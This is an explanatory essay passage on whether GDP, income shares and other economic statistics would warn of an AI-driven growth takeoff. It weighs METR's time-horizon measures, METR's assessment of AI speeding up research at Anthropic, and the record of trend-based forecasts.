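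Spending on information-processing equipment is also a small part of the economy, at less than 2 per cent of American GDP in 2024 according to Trammell and Korinek. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. That stock has doubled about every ten months. If all the chips did research, total research effort would double at once and, at that rate, reach five times its original level after twenty months. Moving chips from serving customers to doing research requires no new purchases, so it would not change the investment figures.

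National accounts would not record the extra discoveries either. Statisticians generally value the research a firm does for itself at what it cost, because nobody buys the result. If AI lets a company make two years' progress for what one year's progress used to cost, the recorded value of its research stays the same.

An AI company's models can also become more capable long before anyone outside the company uses them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data on Anthropic's public models are compatible with a single jump in capability and no lasting acceleration, and that only data on its unreleased models make the acceleration clear. GDP statistics include an AI model's work only once it contributes to something that people buy or firms invest in.

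The statistics then take time to compile and publish. The first estimate of American GDP comes out about a month after the quarter ends, and revisions continue for years. Some of the most relevant data come out much less often. Trammell told Epoch AI in an interview that supply-chain figures detailed enough to isolate semiconductors appear only every five years.

Suppose a company fully automates its AI research in January 2028 and starts selling the resulting models a year later, and its customers become more productive from July 2029. The first GDP figures to reflect this would come out in October 2029, and economists might need another year of data to distinguish the change from noise. In those nearly three years, the company would have made about five and a half years' progress at its old pace, even if its research had only doubled in speed.

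A fast-growing series can stay too small to notice until late, then become obvious quickly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion of annualised revenue by July 2026. That is about 0.3 per cent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. The leading AI companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. At that rate it would equal 10 per cent of GDP in little more than two years, though few companies keep up such growth.

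GDP might understate even a takeoff that had already begun. Growth in real GDP is an average of the growth of different goods, weighted by their shares of spending. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell says these weights tend to favour goods in the middle of their development, because a good's share is small while it is new and scarce, and small again once technology has made it almost free. If AI doubles the output of something that takes 1 per cent of spending, GDP rises by only 1 per cent. Trammell thinks measured growth could therefore stay fairly low for a while after full automation, when the world already looked very different, though he would find it strange if it stayed near today's rate indefinitely.

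### From automated research to a takeoff

Automated research alone would not necessarily cause a takeoff. If AI does the research but production still needs people, a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output, and eventually the stock of machines available for research, by about 1 per cent. With Jones and Tonetti's values, research effort would have to grow three times as fast as technology to sustain the improvement. Trammell and Korinek find that the long-run growth rate of technology would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

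Returns to research look much higher in the fields closest to AI. According to the cited estimates, a 1 per cent increase in research effort has supported efficiency gains of more than 1 per cent in AI software and about 5 per cent in semiconductors. AI could therefore improve explosively while other technologies did not. If this led to a takeoff, it would most likely be because automated research sped up the development of machines that can do everything else. Production would still have to change before growth did, but the warning period might last a few years instead of several decades.

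### How much should flat indicators reassure us?

The probabilities in this example are made up. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to a production-first takeoff within the next ten years, 20 per cent to a research-first one and 60 per cent to neither. The economic indicators then turn out flat.

| | Chance beforehand | Chance of flat indicators | Product | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
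| Production-first takeoff | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Research-first takeoff | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 23% |
| No takeoff | 60% | 0.95 | 0.57 | 72% |

By Bayes' rule, each final chance is the product in that row divided by the sum of the three products, 0.79. Flat data reduce the total chance of a takeoff from 40 to about 28 per cent. The chance of a takeoff by the production-first route falls by 15 percentage points, while the chance of one by the research-first route rises by almost three, because flat indicators are nearly as likely before a research-first takeoff as without any takeoff.

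Movement in the indicators would be far more informative. On the same numbers, it would imply an 86 per cent chance of a takeoff, with most of that probability on a production-first one.

The result also depends on which route seemed more likely at first. Someone who started with 5 per cent for production-first and 35 per cent for research-first would lower the total only from 40 to 36 per cent. The reduction should be even smaller in practice, because half of the Stanford tracker's series have moved at least mildly towards a takeoff.

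### Measures closer to AI research

The best-known measure of AI's progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a human expert five hours has a time horizon of five hours.

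This horizon comes closer to measuring substitutability than any national statistic, and it can change within weeks of a new model's release. It was doubling about every seven months when Trammell and Korinek revised their survey in 2025, and more recent estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about four years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster one.

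But the measure is becoming less precise as AI improves, because few test tasks are long enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

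METR's update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI kept improving exponentially at some tasks but was weaker where success required judgement. Models also designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. If choosing what to study is a weak link in research, the time horizon could grow very long before AI could do research alone.

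Real work is also harder than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work, using a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. For the same models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

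That is compatible with Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), which reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. An agent that completes half of such tasks may be very useful, but someone still has to check its work. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of only about 20 months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. Five months at one company is a short record, but it is a good reason not to use the benchmark trend to predict when AI will replace workers.

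### Research acceleration at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a more direct test of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

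The main published evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but considers this very uncertain.

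Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) AI improves through better software and more computing power. If only software progress has sped up, it must be two to three times as fast to double the total. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast, which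 is the square of the software speed-up. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed by now at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimated twelvefold.

Squaring assumes that researchers' work has a weight of a half. If the weight is two thirds, making software progress 2.5 times as fast requires them to work about four times as fast instead of six. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates more cautiously from the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff add each day that each researcher is at least twice as productive, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Coding is only part of the job, however, and others at METR disagree with the calculation.

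Even a twofold increase is large by the standards of past automation, and it happened while American growth and productivity looked ordinary. This supports the view that research can accelerate before any effect appears in economic data. The claim about warning may still hold in part, because somebody with access to the right data did see the acceleration.

It is less clear whether such data would come early enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year. But a capability index has no natural unit, so gaining twice as many points a year need not mean that AI becomes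 useful to hauliers or hospitals twice as fast.

### The capital share of AI research

Economists can also apply Nordhaus's test for a rising capital share to research alone. If AI replaces researchers, companies' research spending should shift from salaries to computers long before spending in the whole economy does. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that capital's share of AI research is substantial and growing ever faster.

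The total can mislead because companies also need computers to train models and run experiments, so a larger experiment raises the capital share even if people design every part of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) tracks a narrower measure, the use of AI agents relative to the cost of human labour. The highest daily agent bill for one researcher was $23,000, according to Udinmwen. Over 250 working days that would be almost $6 million, probably several times the researcher's salary. Most researchers presumably spend far less, so the average across all research staff would be a better indicator than the highest bill.

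Like computers' share of national income, this share can fall even while agents take over more tasks. OpenAI also counts experiments and tracks its own capability index. In September 2026, it reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use because research has many other bottlenecks.

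These measures don't show how soon a care home could use a robot or whether a bank would trust an agent with its accounts, but they would still change the earlier Bayesian calculation. Flat economic data had lowered the chance of a takeoff to 28 per cent. If METR's finding is judged three times as likely before a research-first takeoff as in either of the other cases, that chance rises to about 50 per cent. The factor of three is also invented, but the example shows that evidence from a few companies could outweigh reassuring national statistics.

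### How forecasts based on trends have fared

Extrapolating AI's recent progress has mostly given dates that were too late. In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
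| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

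Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and many of his forecasts assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of test scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. Cotra made a similar mistake in January 2026, when she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she considered it much too conservative.

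Some forecasts erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves extremely fast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's numerical measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

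Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so the surprises about AI's abilities have not yet led to surprises in the economy. Eighteen months is too short to draw firm conclusions, and the forecasting errors are not independent, since one faster trend caused many of them. Still, the record is evidence against using a long, slow trend to predict a date, because forecasters who gave weight to the older, slower pace were further off as a result.

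### Could slow adoption give notice?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. For example, an insurer with software that can settle claims must still decide who is liable for mistakes, connect the software to old records and reorganise its staff. Kapoor and colleagues do consider AI transformative, and take seriously the possibility that it will improve itself.

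Slow adoption would turn a sudden advance in AI into a gradual economic change. Suppose AI becomes able to triple an economy's output, but firms take 50 years to make full use of it. Annual growth would average a little over 4 per cent instead of 2. If they took 20 years, it would average almost 8 per cent. A few firms usually adopt a technology first, so growth would probably pass through 3 and 4 per cent on the way up, and income shares would move too. Economists would have years of notice before the largest effects, even if they had missed the advance in AI.

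In Denmark, most employers in exposed occupations adopted chatbots but pay and hours hardly changed, which fits this view well. AI companies' revenue fits it less well, as does Todd's report that AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when forecasters had expected 4 per cent. The argument is weakest for AI research, because a few companies that build the technology and want to use it can reorganise much faster than the average insurer. Slow adoption elsewhere would give warning of the economic effects, but perhaps not of the AI systems that cause them.

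### Limits to running research in parallel

Trammell doubts that research can accelerate without limit just because a company can run more AI researchers. In the Epoch AI interview, he gives the example of engineers trying to speed up an assembly line. More engineers make faster progress, but even an infinite number could make only limited progress in five minutes, because some experiments have to finish before anyone can design the next ones.

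The usual research equation has no such ceiling. Trammell and Korinek therefore consider a version in which

growth of technology = constant × h(A) × f(K)

Here f(K) rises with the capital used for research but never exceeds a fixed limit, and h(A) lets the limit on growth change as technology, A, improves. If research could run at most four times as fast as before, twenty years' worth of progress would take at least five years. New products, investment and changes in income shares would have time to appear.

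*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so METR's assessment does not show where such a ceiling might be.

The ceiling might also rise. Human researchers can share their thoughts only slowly, whereas a company can build one larger AI system instead of many separate ones. Trammell points to professions in which people who work 80 hours a week earn more than twice as much as those who work 40. This suggests that some work is more productive when one person does it than when two people divide it. If so, large AI systems could avoid the slow communication that has always held back human research. Trammell thinks growth will more likely than not reach ten times today's rate within fifty years.

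Competition could also slow research by shortening the time a company expects to profit from a better product before a rival overtakes it. If automated research made every new model obsolete within weeks, investors might refuse to fund the next one. Trammell sees signs of such short-lived leads in the market for language models, where customers quickly switch to whichever company is ahead, though the rapid growth in AI investment suggests that this has not yet deterred investors.

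Trammell and Korinek also suggest that research may need information that only real economic activity can provide. A million virtual engineers, for example, might run out of useful ideas for improving a factory robot and have to wait until more factories used it and reported what went wrong. In that case, AI companies would have to deploy their systems throughout the economy to keep improving them, so revenue, investment and income shares would change while progress was still under way.
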